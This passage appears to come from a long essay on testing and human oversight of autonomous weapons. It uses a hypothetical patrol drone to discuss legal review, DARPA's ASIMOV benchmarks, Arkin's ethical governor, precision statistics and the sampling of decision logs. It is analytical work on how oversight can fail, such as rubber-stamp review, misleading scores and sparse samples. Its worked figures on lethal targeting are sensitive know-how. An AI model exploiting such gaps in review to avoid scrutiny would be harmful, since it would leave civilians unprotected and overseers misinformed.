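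Soldiers often describe proportionality this way. An officer interviewed for the thesis *Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025) said he would accept more collateral damage for a very important target than for a minor one, and that the decision depends on circumstances, time and experience. "A device cannot assess that," he said. Armies do use numbers in these decisions. A legal adviser in the same study explained that planners estimate the collateral damage for each available weapon and prefer an effective weapon that does the least. But a person still considers whether the military benefit justifies that damage. The patrol drone applies a fixed number instead, so whoever chose 50 metres settled thousands of cases in advance, and it would be odd to leave that choice to one engineer.

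However, the argument does not apply to every rule. Schipper separates requirements that a tester can check from the outside, such as staying out of a no-strike area or breaking off when its sensors give conflicting readings, from those that depend on identifying a target correctly or weighing harm. Software can check a million simulated patrols for boundary violations, and a person doing the same would only be slower and make more mistakes.

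The argument also gives only limited support to review during testing. A reviewer at a test range cannot weigh an actual attack, because she cannot know how much a particular tank will matter in some future battle. She can judge an invented case that specifies how much the tank matters, and she might find that the drone's rule gives absurd results, which is worth knowing before anyone launches the drone.

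### Just preparation for war

Philosophers have long discussed when a state may go to war and how it may fight. Some now also ask how it may prepare for war, a question they call *jus ante bellum*. In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, Regan and Davidovic (2023) use this idea to argue that a state must rigorously test weapons that use AI, and review their ability to comply with the law, before deploying them. They accept that a state may keep an army to protect people's basic rights, but argue that it must prepare in ways that minimise the risk of starting a war unjustly or fighting one unjustly. They think AI weapons raise both risks because they tend to be brittle, failing outside the conditions they were built for, and opaque, giving no explanation that an operator can follow.

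This is a stronger duty than Article 36 imposes. Regan and Davidovic want testers to keep testing the weapon throughout its life and to repeat some tests when it moves to a new environment. They also want testers to compare the weapon with the alternatives, including a human doing the same job. Before approving the patrol drone, an army would then have to consider whether a remotely piloted drone would kill fewer civilians, even if the patrol drone met its specification.

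They concede that the number of scenarios to test is immense, and possibly infinite. They propose accepting some risk of failure, making sure that the weapon fails in ways that do little harm, and fielding it gradually. For example, the army might at first let the drone fire by itself only in empty desert, while tests continue for places where people live.

The paper does not directly claim that such testing requires people to look at individual decisions, but part of it suggests this. That part draws on work by the scholars Heather Roff and David Danks, who separate trust that a machine will behave predictably from trust that it will act in line with ethical values. A drone that reliably fires on every ambulance would merit the first kind of trust but not the second. Statistics can support the first kind, but the second requires someone to look at what the drone does and judge whether it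 is right. Even then, "trust" may be too strong a word, because a target classifier does not care about anything, and we trust a colleague in new situations because we know what she cares about.

Fear of rivals can also lead states to neglect this duty. Regan and Davidovic warn of a security dilemma, in which one state's new weapons frighten others into fielding their own without enough testing. They infer a second duty, to avoid setting off an arms race when developing such weapons, for instance by publishing the testing process and not claiming that the weapons give a decisive advantage. One of Schipper's interviewees said that an army without autonomy will be "completely slaughtered", which is unethical too. That may be a good reason to develop the drone but not to skip the tests, since a drone that attacks the wrong vehicles wastes munitions and may hit its own side.

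### Why nobody can review every decision

Suppose engineers run 10,000 simulated patrols for each version of the drone, and the drone meets 20 vehicles on each patrol. That makes 200,000 decisions. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need nearly 1,700 hours to review them all, or about 42 working weeks. By then the engineers would have released several more versions.

More reviewers would help with the workload, but they would not always agree. Two experienced officers can disagree about an attack on a tank beside a block of flats without either being mistaken about the facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people may disagree about whether a system tracks the relevant reasons because they disagree about the norms themselves. An army could take a majority vote, but the result would reflect the opinions of whichever officers it picked. Such disagreement is a separate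 problem from the errors that experiments have found in people who check a machine's work.

Sign-off can also become a formality. A reviewer who has approved 900 engagements in a row and is under pressure to finish by Friday will probably approve the next one. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes how the person nearest the system can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for failures that the wider organisation produced, especially when human involvement amounts to rubber-stamping. The term usually refers to operators, but it would apply equally to a junior test reviewer who signed for every engagement without influencing any of them. Such a review would not make civilians any safer.

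These are good objections to reviewing everything. They are weaker against a more selective review, and much depends on what people examine.

People can review **individual decisions**, using the drone's sensor data to judge whether it should have fired. They can review **the rules software uses to score decisions**. Software can mark all 200,000 decisions as right or wrong in minutes, as in the method of Abbass and colleagues for scoring simulated decisions, but people have to write the rules and can check them. Or they can review **the final evidence**, by reading the totals, the known faults and the list of what wasn't tested before they approve or refuse the weapon.

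People still need to review some of the weapon's decisions, partly to check the scoring standards. Reviewing the standards themselves is the best use of limited time because one page of rules governs every score, but an error on that page also affects every score. If the rules count destroyed ambulances as successes, the final evidence will look excellent, and an official who reads only the totals cannot detect the error. Someone who watches a few replays might notice it in a minute.

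People should choose carefully which decisions they review. If one encounter in a thousand involves an ambulance, a random sample of 1,000 decisions will contain about one such case. The full set of 200,000 contains about 200, and a reviewer could look at every one in under two hours, provided that someone thought of ambulances beforehand and had the simulation label them. She could do the same for cases close to the firing threshold and for those on which versions 2 and 3 disagree. Reviewing these cases is feasible and gives her a real chance of finding a problem.

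### Can earlier review replace judgement in the attack?

Many opponents of autonomous weapons would regard all of this as irrelevant. The Stop Killer Robots campaign holds that no machine should decide over life and death, because machines lack human judgement and do not understand the context in which they act. The philosopher Peter Asaro and others argue that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. The ICRC is more moderate and would allow some autonomous weapons against military objects. *Meaningful human command* (2023) recounts the ICRC's worry that the effects of these weapons are difficult to anticipate and limit. The ICRC wants limits on where, for how long and on what scale forces use them, so that a person can still exercise judgement about a specific attack.

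The practical form of this objection is that a reviewer cannot know months in advance that a school will move into the building next to the tank. The principled form is that letting a machine choose whom to kill offends human dignity even if it chooses well. Better tests can help with the practical problem but not with the principled objection, because a machine with a perfect score would still be choosing whom to kill.

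Others reply that soldiers are an imperfect standard. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than people do, because they don't act out of fear or revenge and don't need to shoot first to protect themselves. If a well-tested drone would kill fewer civilians than a frightened crew, then requiring the crew would mean more civilian deaths. This is a serious argument, but so far it is mostly conditional. Showing that the drone is safer requires comparing its results with those of human crews in the same situations. Even if drones had a lower error rate, an army that no longer needed crews might launch far more attacks and so kill more civilians.

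Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a legal reply from Mark Roorda, who thinks NATO's existing targeting procedures can preserve control even if nobody takes part in the final engagement. He argues that commanders who follow the procedures will launch the weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and that they are clearly to blame if they launch it elsewhere. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control an outcome from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that these procedures give commanders enough understanding of the weapon. In 2018 they also thought existing systems were too inflexible to choose targets unsupervised in unstructured surroundings, though they left open the possibility that future systems could.

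Some proposals lie between these positions. Kate Devitt's *Meaningful human command* suggests that commanders write advance control directives before deployment, setting out how the weapon should act and who takes responsibility. *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, rejects a single standard for all weapons. According to Schipper's account of their model, people should by default select the targets or choose among them, and states could agree on narrow exceptions, mainly for weapons that attack objects in structured environments. Even those exceptions require a human who approves attacks or can stop them. The patrol drone would not meet this requirement, because nobody supervises its attacks.

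Much of the practical disagreement is about how long a commander's judgement stays valid. If she sends the patrol drone over empty desert for an hour, she can reasonably foresee what it will meet, and her decision to launch comes close to a decision about each attack. If she sends it over farmland for a week, her judgement will be out of date by the first evening. Test reviewers can't make the judgement for her, but they can find out which changes on the ground cause the drone to make errors, and so tell her how long her judgement will hold. The practical objection therefore supports both tight limits on use and careful review. Anyone who accepts the objection of principle will still want the drone banned.

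Limits on autonomy also tend to loosen. In Ukraine, some drones now fly the last stretch to a target autonomously to get past jamming. A legal policymaker told Schipper that the next manufacturer will offer autonomy for the last two miles, and the one after that for the last three.

### The Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework

Ilse Verdiesen, whose doctorate the Dutch army supported, developed a framework with colleagues to show where oversight is missing. In her dissertation, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), she prefers "oversight" to "meaningful human control", partly because disciplines define control differently and the literature offers no consistent concept that an army could use. In engineering and the military, control also usually means the ability to cause or prevent an outcome directly. Verdiesen has in mind weapons that nobody can stop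 after launch, so nobody has this kind of control over them from then on.

The framework is a grid of nine boxes. Its columns are the periods before, during and after use. Its rows are the technology, the people who work with it, and the institutions that govern them. Verdiesen and her colleagues filled the boxes with the instruments that the Dutch armed forces already use for ordinary weapons:

| | Before use | During use | After use |
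|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Mandate for the mission | Targeting process | Evaluation for parliament |
| People | Rules of engagement | Forward air controller, who directs the release of weapons | After-action report, which goes to the public prosecutor |
| Technology | Setting for how freely a weapon may fire | Feedback loop, in some guided missiles | Assessment of the damage |

Two boxes in the middle column are weak for an autonomous weapon, because no person directs the individual attacks and no independent institution monitors them as they happen. The weapon's own feedback loop still works, but it only keeps the weapon working towards the goal it already has. Oversight therefore depends more on the columns on either side.

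The grid is useful because each box depends on others. An after-action report on the patrol drone, for example, is of little use if the drone's technology kept no records. But the framework only shows that something is missing, not what to put there. It also includes little about testing. None of the three Dutch instruments in the "before" column is a test or a legal weapons review, although most of the work on an autonomous weapon takes place in those two processes. Schipper adds both, putting legal review in the institutional box and tested, validated performance in the technical one.

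### What the Dutch army study found

In his master's thesis at Radboud University, Schipper tries to check the framework against an actual army. He analysed three policy documents, from the Dutch parliament, NATO and two Dutch advisory bodies, and drew on eleven interviews with four commanders, two policymakers, two legal advisers, two military AI specialists and a Ukrainian drone commander. He collected the material in April and May 2025.

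The respondents took the law of war seriously and described it as part of being a professional soldier, but they were less sure how to apply it to software. A technical manager saw testing a neural network as the job of the defence procurement organisation, "not different from conventional weapons". A legal expert considered it an open question which parts of the software lawyers must be able to see for an Article 36 review. Another respondent would refuse to buy a system whose makers could not explain or trace its decisions. A military programmer said, "You also cannot test for things you do not expect." Testers can prepare for a tank wrapped in aluminium foil if they have heard of the trick, but not for a type of tank that nobody has seen.

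Their concerns about responsibility were much like those of Matthias and Sparrow. One asked whether to blame the programmers, the commander or the company, and which company, since several may have supplied software for the same weapon. Another objected that a state can pay reparations while the programmer goes free.

Respondents also saw problems with human reporting. After the Dutch bombing of Hawija in Iraq, which killed civilians, the initial report listed collateral damage as "none" when the accurate entry was "unknown". Soldiers may also feel that reporting truthfully betrays a comrade. Some respondents therefore hoped that an autonomous weapon's logs would be more reliable than memory, though a munition that explodes on its target may destroy its logs.

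Schipper concludes that the framework works well for identifying gaps but poorly for filling them. He places the most serious weakness in the technical box before use. If testers cannot show that the weapon will recognise targets in surroundings unlike those in its training data, lawyers and commanders have no reliable evidence to work from. To deal with opaque software, he also considers the Glass Box framework, which turns values into requirements on a system's inputs and outputs and then monitors whether the system meets them. He finds it adequate for rules such as staying inside an area, but not for distinction or proportionality.

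Schipper's eleven interviews are enough to show that a problem exists. If a legal expert inside the organisation does not know what software a review must cover, the organisation has probably not settled the question. But the interviews cannot show how common any opinion is among Dutch soldiers or in other armies. Schipper picked the participants for their expertise, and several were working to introduce autonomy themselves. He had no access to classified material and interpreted the interviews alone. The Dutch army was also still experimenting with autonomous weapons, so most respondents were predicting how oversight would work.

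No one applied the framework to a weapon, either, so the study cannot show whether it would stop a bad one. Researchers could test this by giving two review teams the same drone with a hidden fault, letting only one team use the framework, and seeing which team finds the fault.

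## How can ethical and legal performance be measured?

Testers can readily measure the patrol drone's aim because everyone agrees on what counts as hitting a tank. To measure whether the drone behaves lawfully, someone must first specify what counts as lawful behaviour on a test range. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its 2025 guidebook that requirements do not define ethical actions in a form that testers can check by experiment.

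Under the department's five ethical principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. According to the guidebook, no clear standards exist for testing whether autonomous systems meet these principles, and agencies can interpret the principles differently. The guidebook lists nine general methods that can help, including assurance cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptable for a stated use) and testing after delivery, but testers still need to know which behaviour is right.

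None of the five principles mentions distinction or proportionality by name, and some describe the people who build a weapon more than the weapon. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), a call for proposals from the Pentagon's research agency, gives developers' use of transparent and auditable methods as an example of "traceable". Even ten thousand simulated drone patrols would produce no evidence about those methods, so a reviewer would have to read the contractor's files.

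### Turning a legal rule into a test item

A test item needs a rule, a behaviour that testers can observe, a scenario that calls for it, and a criterion for passing. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School have proposed doing this in the contract. They list legal and ethical risks that a buyer can rewrite as "shall statements", which oblige the supplier to deliver something measurable. For the patrol drone, three items might look like this:

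| Rule | Observable behaviour | Scenario | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Leaves marked medical vehicles alone | An armoured ambulance drives among troop carriers, with its red cross visible at 800 metres | Holds fire on the ambulance in every run, and selects at least 95% of the troop carriers |
| Precautions | Waits if a short delay would spare civilians | A bus will pass a parked tank within 20 seconds | Fires only once the bus is 200 metres away |
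| Proportionality | Respects a limit on expected civilian deaths | A tank stands against an occupied block of flats, and the commander has set a limit for that type of target | Holds fire or refers the case whenever the expected deaths exceed the limit |

An engineer can program all three, but each item leaves out part of the rule.

The test item for distinction checks for a red cross because a camera can detect one. But the law protects an ambulance because of what it does, so an ambulance with mud over its cross is still protected, while a civilian van carrying shells to the front can be a lawful target. The item also doesn't cover people. It is unlawful to attack a tank crew climbing out with their hands up, but the drone assesses only the tank.

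The law requires feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends on the situation. Waiting 20 seconds before striking does little harm if the tank is parked, but it could get soldiers killed if the tank is about to fire on a platoon. The rule also applies to the planners who choose the weapon and when to attack, and no test of the drone can establish whether they chose well.

Proportionality loses the most meaning when it is turned into a measurable test, because whoever set the limit on civilian harm has already weighed that harm against the military advantage. The test checks only whether the drone can estimate the expected harm and compare it with the limit. This is still useful, because a drone that cannot detect whether the flats are occupied will exceed any limit.

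A rule's meaning can also change when it is written into software. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues describe proportionality as avoiding "an excessive amount of force" in achieving the objective. That description leaves out civilian harm. The drone could use its smallest missile, with no more force than it takes to destroy the tank, and still kill far too many people in the flats. It would nevertheless pass a test item based on this description.

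Engineers should therefore not write the items alone. For Athena AI, an Australian program that warns operators about people and objects they are not allowed to attack, a former military legal officer supplied the first scenarios, and academics, defence scientists and people from industry reviewed them. Lawyers, philosophers and human factors experts then worked with the developers on how the rules might be coded. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) reports that this produced a 70-page framework, which the team reviews every six months in light of the neural network's performance and any changes in the law. The program looks for signs of surrender and injury as well as protective symbols, so it covers some of what the ambulance test misses. However, people involved in the project wrote the article, and it gives no error rates. Athena AI also only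 advises an operator, who can overrule it.

### Why 95% accuracy can mean mostly wrong targets

Suppose testers show the patrol drone 10,000 objects, of which 200 are lawful targets. It correctly identifies 98% of the targets and rejects 95% of the other objects.

| | Lawful targets | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone would engage | 196 | 490 | 686 |
| Drone would leave alone | 4 | 9,310 | 9,314 |
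| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The drone classifies 9,506 objects correctly, so its overall accuracy is 95%. But only 196 of the 686 objects it would engage, or 29%, are lawful targets. Other objects outnumber targets 49 to 1, so the small share of them that the drone mistakes for targets is still larger than the number of targets it identifies correctly.

Overall accuracy is nearly useless here, because a drone that never fired would be right about 9,800 objects and score 98%, higher than the real drone's score. The 98% identification rate matters to a commander who wants the tanks destroyed, but a lawyer can learn nothing from it about civilians.

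A legal reviewer needs the 29%, which statisticians call precision. It is the share of the drone's chosen targets that are lawful, and it is the closest measure of distinction because it shows what the drone is likely to hit when it fires. She also needs to know what the 490 wrong choices were. If they were all rocks, the drone would waste missiles, but if 40 were ambulances, it would be unfit for use anywhere near ambulances.

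Precision depends on where the army uses the drone. If half of the 10,000 objects were lawful targets, the same software would pick 4,900 of them and 250 other objects, so its precision would be 95%. A manufacturer could honestly report that figure from a test range crowded with tanks. The reviewer should therefore ask for the error rate for each kind of object and an estimate of how many of each the drone will meet in the intended area. She can then calculate the precision for that area, and someone can recalculate it if the army moves the drone.

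For nine out of ten chosen targets to be lawful in the original mix, the drone could wrongly choose only about 22 of the 9,800 other objects, so its software would have to improve enough to reject 99.8% of them. Referring low-confidence cases to a person would help, provided that these include the cases the software would otherwise get wrong.

DARPA's call for proposals suggests that similar tables may one day count "ethical" true and false positives. This works for ambulances because everyone agrees how to classify them. For the tank beside the flats, someone has to decide what the right decision is before the drone's decision can be counted as an error.

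### Arkin's ethical governor

Researchers tried to put the law of war into software well before current AI. In 2009, Ronald Arkin and two colleagues described a prototype called an ethical governor, a separate module that intercepted any lethal action generated by the weapon's planning software and checked it against the law of war, the rules of engagement and a requirement of proportionality.

In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan expressed each constraint in a logical form that a computer could evaluate. A simplified constraint for the patrol drone might be "if the target is outside the marked area, firing is forbidden". When the governor had to intervene, it alerted the operator to the possible violation and notified the planning software, which could look for another plan.

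This design appeals to reviewers because a lawyer can read the list of constraints and object to a particular one, which she could not do with the weights of a neural network. If the governor blocks an attack, she can also find out which constraint was responsible.

In a scenario from Arkin that has become a standard example, an uncrewed aircraft is permitted to attack certain enemy forces inside designated zones, and it finds an enemy convoy in one of them. There is a hospital a short distance to the west, a block of flats to the north, and a lone taxi to the south. The aircraft's controller tries to attack, and the software must determine whether the rules allow the attack.

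By that point in the scenario, the aircraft has correctly identified the convoy and has the hospital's location. The demonstration therefore tested whether software could apply rules to correct facts, not whether cameras could supply those facts, whether damage estimates would be accurate in a real street, or whether the list of rules was complete.

This omission would be serious for the patrol drone. If the image classifier labels an ambulance as a troop carrier, the governor receives that label and finds no constraint against firing. Even a flawless governor could let through all 490 wrong choices in the earlier example, unless something else in the scene triggered a constraint. To test the weapon as a whole, engineers would have to connect the governor to the drone's real classifier, so that the test includes the classifier's mistakes.

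### Weighting ethical concerns in a simulation

A governor only permits or blocks an attack, but testers who run thousands of simulations may also want to rank the results or steer the simulator towards the most troubling cases. To do so, they have to combine several concerns into one score, because one patrol might protect friendly troops but endanger civilians while another does the reverse. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* that software calculate the weight of each concern from the simulation data, since asking a person every time would take far too long.

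People contribute before and after the simulation but do not judge individual decisions while it runs. Beforehand, they design the measures, which for civilian harm might cover physical, functional, economic, psychological and social harm. The decision-maker approves each measure as an acceptable stand-in for the concern, with a scale that reflects the concern's importance. Afterwards, a commander chooses from a few remaining options and considers anything that could not be measured.

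Akay and colleagues base the weights on variance, a measure of how widely results spread around their average, because a concern that always comes out the same can't help anyone choose. For example, if casualties are high in every scenario, they get less weight. This may be reasonable for choosing between options, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to field a weapon, because civilian deaths would count for less in the score of a drone that killed many civilians on every patrol. Reviewers would also need a fixed limit on civilian harm.

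The paper's example involves an autonomous weapon and a small enemy armoured formation that is slowly approaching friendly troops on patrol. Sensors and intelligence reports have found no civilians nearby. There are two versions of the situation: in scenario 1 protecting the troops is more prominent, while scenario 2 is ethically more complex and the weapon is less likely to engage. The method is supposed to rank the two by how favourable it is to use the weapon. Each scenario has an average score for two concerns, with the variance in brackets:

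| | Force protection | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 15 (7.0) | 4 (1.0) |
| Scenario 2 | 8 (2.5) | 10 (4.0) |

The first of the three methods works as follows:

1. For each concern, divide each scenario's variance by the total for both. Force protection gives shares of 74% and 26%, and proportionality gives 20% and 80%.
2. Calculate the entropy of each pair of shares, a quantity that is highest when the two shares are equal.
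3. Scale the two entropies so that they add up to one. The weights are 0.54 for force protection and 0.46 for proportionality.
4. Multiply the average scores by these weights and add them up. Scenario 1 gets 9.94 and scenario 2 gets 8.92, so scenario 1 wins.

In the second method, a human expert estimates the shares beforehand. A concern gets more weight the further the simulated shares are from the expert's estimate. This gives proportionality a weight of 0.93 and ranks scenario 2 first, by 9.86 to 4.77. The third method again uses only the data, gives both concerns equal weight, and puts scenario 1 slightly ahead. The weapon and its results are the same each time, so the ranking depends on which formula the testers pick. Akay and colleagues take this as a reason to include human judgement.

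The first method also seems to contain a mistake. Akay and colleagues want to give less weight to a concern whose variance is similar for every option, but entropy is highest in that case, so the formula gives that concern more weight. Subtracting each entropy from its maximum would match their reasoning and make the weights about 0.38 and 0.62. Scenario 2 would then win by 9.25 to 8.15. An official who saw only the final ranking could not notice this.

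The example used no weapon software. The scores are 1,200 random samples that stand in for a simulation, and Akay and colleagues assume that the weapon's target recognition is trustworthy, as in Arkin's convoy scenario. Their most important assumption is that somebody has already found adequate measures of each ethical concern. They acknowledge this and leave the measurement of proportionality to future work, but it is the hardest part of the problem. If the measure of civilian harm counts only people outdoors, it will treat the block of flats as empty, and no choice of weights will correct that error.

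They also suggest that an autonomous weapon could itself use the method to decide whether to fire, with or without a human's estimate. In that case, testers should not score the weapon with the same weights, because they would be judging it by its own standards.

### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

ASIMOV, a DARPA programme, is a more ambitious attempt to measure the ethics of autonomous weapons. It funds benchmarks that rate the ethical difficulty of a military scenario and a weapon's readiness to act in it. It does not develop weapons or their algorithms. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) named seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales, where Akay and colleagues work. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

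The plan has two 12-month phases. Contractors build simulators and generate scenarios in which a weapon looks for targets on the ground. They then make the scenarios harder, for instance with poorer communications, changed rules of engagement or a deceptive enemy. The benchmark is supposed to cover the weapon's intermediate steps as well as its final decision, so developers have to give testers access to the software's internal information.

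DARPA set three measures of success, all of which grade the benchmark and not the weapon:

| Measure | DARPA's example | Target, phase 1 | Target, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the share of scenarios the benchmark can assess | 800 of 1,000 scenarios is 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability: how steady the scores are under small changes | 30 matching scores out of 50 similar scenarios is 60% | 68% | 95% |
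| Compactness: how few inputs the benchmark needs | Cutting 100 inputs to 40 gives 2.5 | None | Not yet set |

A benchmark could meet these targets and still be wrong. DARPA defines repeatability as how often the benchmark returns the "correct" level, but its example counts only whether scores match. A benchmark that applied a bad scoring rule every time would produce closely matching scores.

The plan also provides for an advisory group on ethical, legal and societal implications to review the algorithms between versions, assessing their ethical performance for each test iteration "from a human vantage point". The call does not specify how many decisions the group should review or what happens if it objects.

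In later work with Lockheed Martin under a DARPA contract, Arkin and colleagues propose a score made up of a number and an optional letter. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, one means it meets a legal minimum defined by a military lawyer, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. The letters mark ethical abilities beyond what the law requires, such as deliberately accepting a disadvantage to reduce civilian harm. Keeping the legal and ethical ratings separate is sensible, because ethical merit elsewhere should not offset an illegal attack. It is less clear what being 20% more lawful than the minimum would mean. The paper describes the method but reports no test results.

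### What the first results show

The most detailed results so far come from a team that includes Kitware, which received a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract (Kitware, 2024). *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes et al., 2026) breaks the five defence principles down into 135 "observables", each of which a simulated weapon either passes or fails. For example, to pass one observable on vehicle detection, the software must detect a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames in which it appears, with a confidence above 0.35.

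Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simulated quadcopter that searches an area for military equipment such as a mobile radar. The 215 test configurations varied the direction of approach, how well the target was concealed, how many civilians were nearby, and how close they were. The quadcopter's software was good at telling military from civilian objects, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets when bystanders were close to them, even in easy scenarios. Diller and colleagues conclude that the software should not be deployed where bystanders are likely.

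This result is useful because the software would have passed a test of classification alone, but the fault is also fairly easy to catch. The paper's conditions for engaging a target cover confidence, repeated sightings and consistent labels, but not bystanders. The benchmark may simply have shown that nobody had written a rule about them. Diller and colleagues tested one simple system and did not compare the scores with the judgement of lawyers or officers.

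The scores also need careful reading, because failing an item can raise them. Each item has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and a group's score is the difficulty of the easiest item the weapon passed. A failed item drops out of this score and lowers a separate "confidence" figure. In the paper's example, a weapon passes everything on its first run and scores 30 with 100% confidence. On the second run it fails the easiest item, and its score rises to 50 while its confidence falls to about 67%. Diller and colleagues chose this method so that users could follow successes and failures separately, but an official who looks only at the score would prefer the second run.

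"Ethical difficulty" can also mean little more than poor visibility. The paper's sample table for vehicle detection rates difficulty by time of day, rain, fog and altitude. These conditions make an ambulance harder to recognise, but deciding whether to attack a tank beside a block of flats is just as hard in clear daylight.

Duality AI (2025) announced that the CoVar and Kitware teams share its simulator, Falcon. Sharing it probably saves money, but if Falcon renders ambulances badly, both benchmarks could have the same flaw.

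### Who should set the thresholds?

The law of war sets no numerical thresholds for performance, so someone has to decide that half of the camera frames is enough or that 29% precision is too low. ASIMOV's plan calls for initial performance thresholds for each contractor's benchmark at the end of the first phase, and some of those contractors make weapons. A philosopher on a rejected team complained to The New Republic that DARPA was paying Raytheon, now part of RTX, to work out the ethics of weapons it would make. Peter Asaro, a longtime critic of autonomous weapons, was less surprised that contractors might set the terms, saying that they do so anyway.

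Testers need contractors' knowledge of what the software can do, but a company should not set the pass mark for a product it wants to sell. It would be better to divide the work. Military lawyers can list what the drone must never do, such as attack a vehicle it has identified as a marked ambulance, and good results on other tests should not offset a failure on that list. The officials who will approve the weapon can set acceptable error rates for each kind of area, since they will have to answer for the errors. Engineers can advise both groups on what can be measured.

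Evaluators should set thresholds for ethical and legal performance before they see the test results. Otherwise, if a drone rejects 95% of non-targets and the army wants it by spring, 95% will start to look like a reasonable standard. The Department of Defense describes a similar dilemma in its guidebook. Commanders urgently want a system for an operation, and using it now could save lives, but some conditions remain untested and the system has already misbehaved several times. The guidebook leaves open whether they may use it. Setting thresholds in advance would not remove the dilemma, but an official who wanted to use the system despite them would at least have to record that she was overriding them.

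Reviewers will sometimes disagree, and how to resolve a disagreement should depend on its cause. If they disagree about whether a drone detected a bus, engineers can check the recording. If they disagree about whether a civilian van carrying ammunition is a lawful target, senior lawyers can settle the army's interpretation of the law and rewrite the test item.

Disagreements about proportionality are harder to resolve, since the result of a majority vote depends on which officers the army picks. Suppose six of ten officers would hold fire on a tank beside a block of flats and four would shoot. If the scoring software treats the majority view as correct, it marks the drone wrong for shooting, even though four experienced officers would have done the same.

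A more honest report would leave such cases out of the pass-or-fail score and show how the reviewers split. The approving officials could then require the drone to refer similar cases to a person. But version 2 referred more cases than the person at the radio could handle. If that happens again, the army may have to keep the drone away from places where people live.

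## What methods do reviewers have for examining a weapon's decisions?

Reviewers can replay the patrol drone's choices, read the software's records of them, try to provoke bad ones, or study the design and test evidence without watching the drone. The Department of Defense lists 29 methods and practices for testing autonomous systems in its 2025 guidebook and warns that none produces enough evidence on its own to justify confidence in a system. Many are mainly for engineers, such as keeping critical code separate from the rest, but several give reviewers something to judge.

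### Replaying encounters

Live, virtual and constructive testing mixes real equipment with simulation. The live part might be a real patrol drone flying over a test range, the virtual part a soldier at a simulated radio console, and the constructive part a convoy that exists only in a computer. Testers can make the convoy appear to the drone as if its camera had picked it up. They can present a simulated ambulance or crowd the same way, without endangering anyone.

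A reviewer then watches a recording of one encounter, with the drone's images, a map and the action the drone took. She decides whether it should have fired, held fire or referred the case to a person. She should look at the images before the people who wrote the scenario tell her what each vehicle really is. Attackers are legally judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and a reviewer who already knows that a truck was full of refugees would find almost any attack on it reckless.

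Replays are a good way to find mistakes in telling civilians from combatants, provided that the scenarios are hard enough. In *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) wants testers to try each system on thousands of ambiguous scenarios, such as a convoy of identical pickup trucks of a kind that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. Callahan works for Scale AI, which sells AI testing, but the advice is sound, because a drone that can tell a tank from a school bus in clear weather may still fail in ambiguous cases.

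To test proportionality, Callahan would give tactical problems to AI systems that recommend attacks. Testers would check whether the AI proposes a smaller munition, another angle of attack or a way to avoid using force. This is worth doing, but choosing a less harmful way to reach the same goal is mainly a precaution rather than a judgement of proportionality. He would also check whether the AI recognises excessive harm, which requires somebody to supply the right answer.

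The main weakness of replays is limited coverage. The Department of Defense estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy actions could combine into billions or trillions of situations. A fast simulator can run many of them, but only by simplifying them. Realistic trials are accurate but slow and expensive. The Department therefore recommends running large simulated batches first, then staging the most informative cases realistically. If the results differ, the simulation is usually wrong, and engineers have to fix it and rerun the batch.

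Under this approach, testers save money by leaving the cases the software handles easily in simulation out of the live trials. This is risky for the patrol drone. If the simulator draws red crosses too sharply, the drone will easily pass every simulated ambulance test, and nobody will test it with a real ambulance. A careful reviewer would insist on live trials of some "easy" cases if a mistake in them would be grave.

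### Recording the software's internal states

A replay shows what the drone did but not why. Engineers can add tools that record the software's internal states, including sensor readings, its picture of the surroundings and the steps that led to its decision. The Department of Defense calls this cognitive instrumentation.

Suppose version 3 of the patrol drone's software encounters an ambulance and holds fire. A reviewer watching the replay marks the decision as correct, but then finds in the record that the software labelled the vehicle a troop carrier with 93% confidence and held fire only because someone was walking nearby. On an empty road, it would have destroyed the ambulance. The record lets her judge whether the drone had an acceptable reason for holding fire, and catch a fault before it causes a bad outcome.

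The records also help engineers tell whether a fault came from a coding error, a weak algorithm, poor training data or a broken sensor, each of which needs a different repair.

These records are less helpful with neural networks. The record can contain the label "troop carrier" and the 93%, but it may not explain why the network gave that label to that image. The Department acknowledges that testers may need separate tools to explain AI components, that the volume of data can overwhelm testers, and that resources for cognitive instrumentation are currently lacking. Engineers have to design the recording system into the software, so an army that buys a finished drone may not have the records it needs.

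### Sampling the decision logs

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by the British defence scientists Boardman and McNeish, includes reviewing a system's behaviour afterwards among the ways people can oversee military AI. Even with good records, nobody can read them all, so the practical problem is choosing which decisions to review.

Suppose a test run produces 5,000 decisions, 10 of them unlawful, and a reviewer reads 200 at random.

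1. Each unlawful decision has a 4,800 in 5,000 chance, or 96%, of being outside her sample.
2. The chance that all ten are outside it is about 0.96 multiplied by itself ten times, or 66%.
3. If she recognises only 80% of the violations she reads, her chance of catching any particular one falls from 4% to 3.2%.
4. The chance that she finds none is then about 0.968 multiplied by itself ten times, or 72%.

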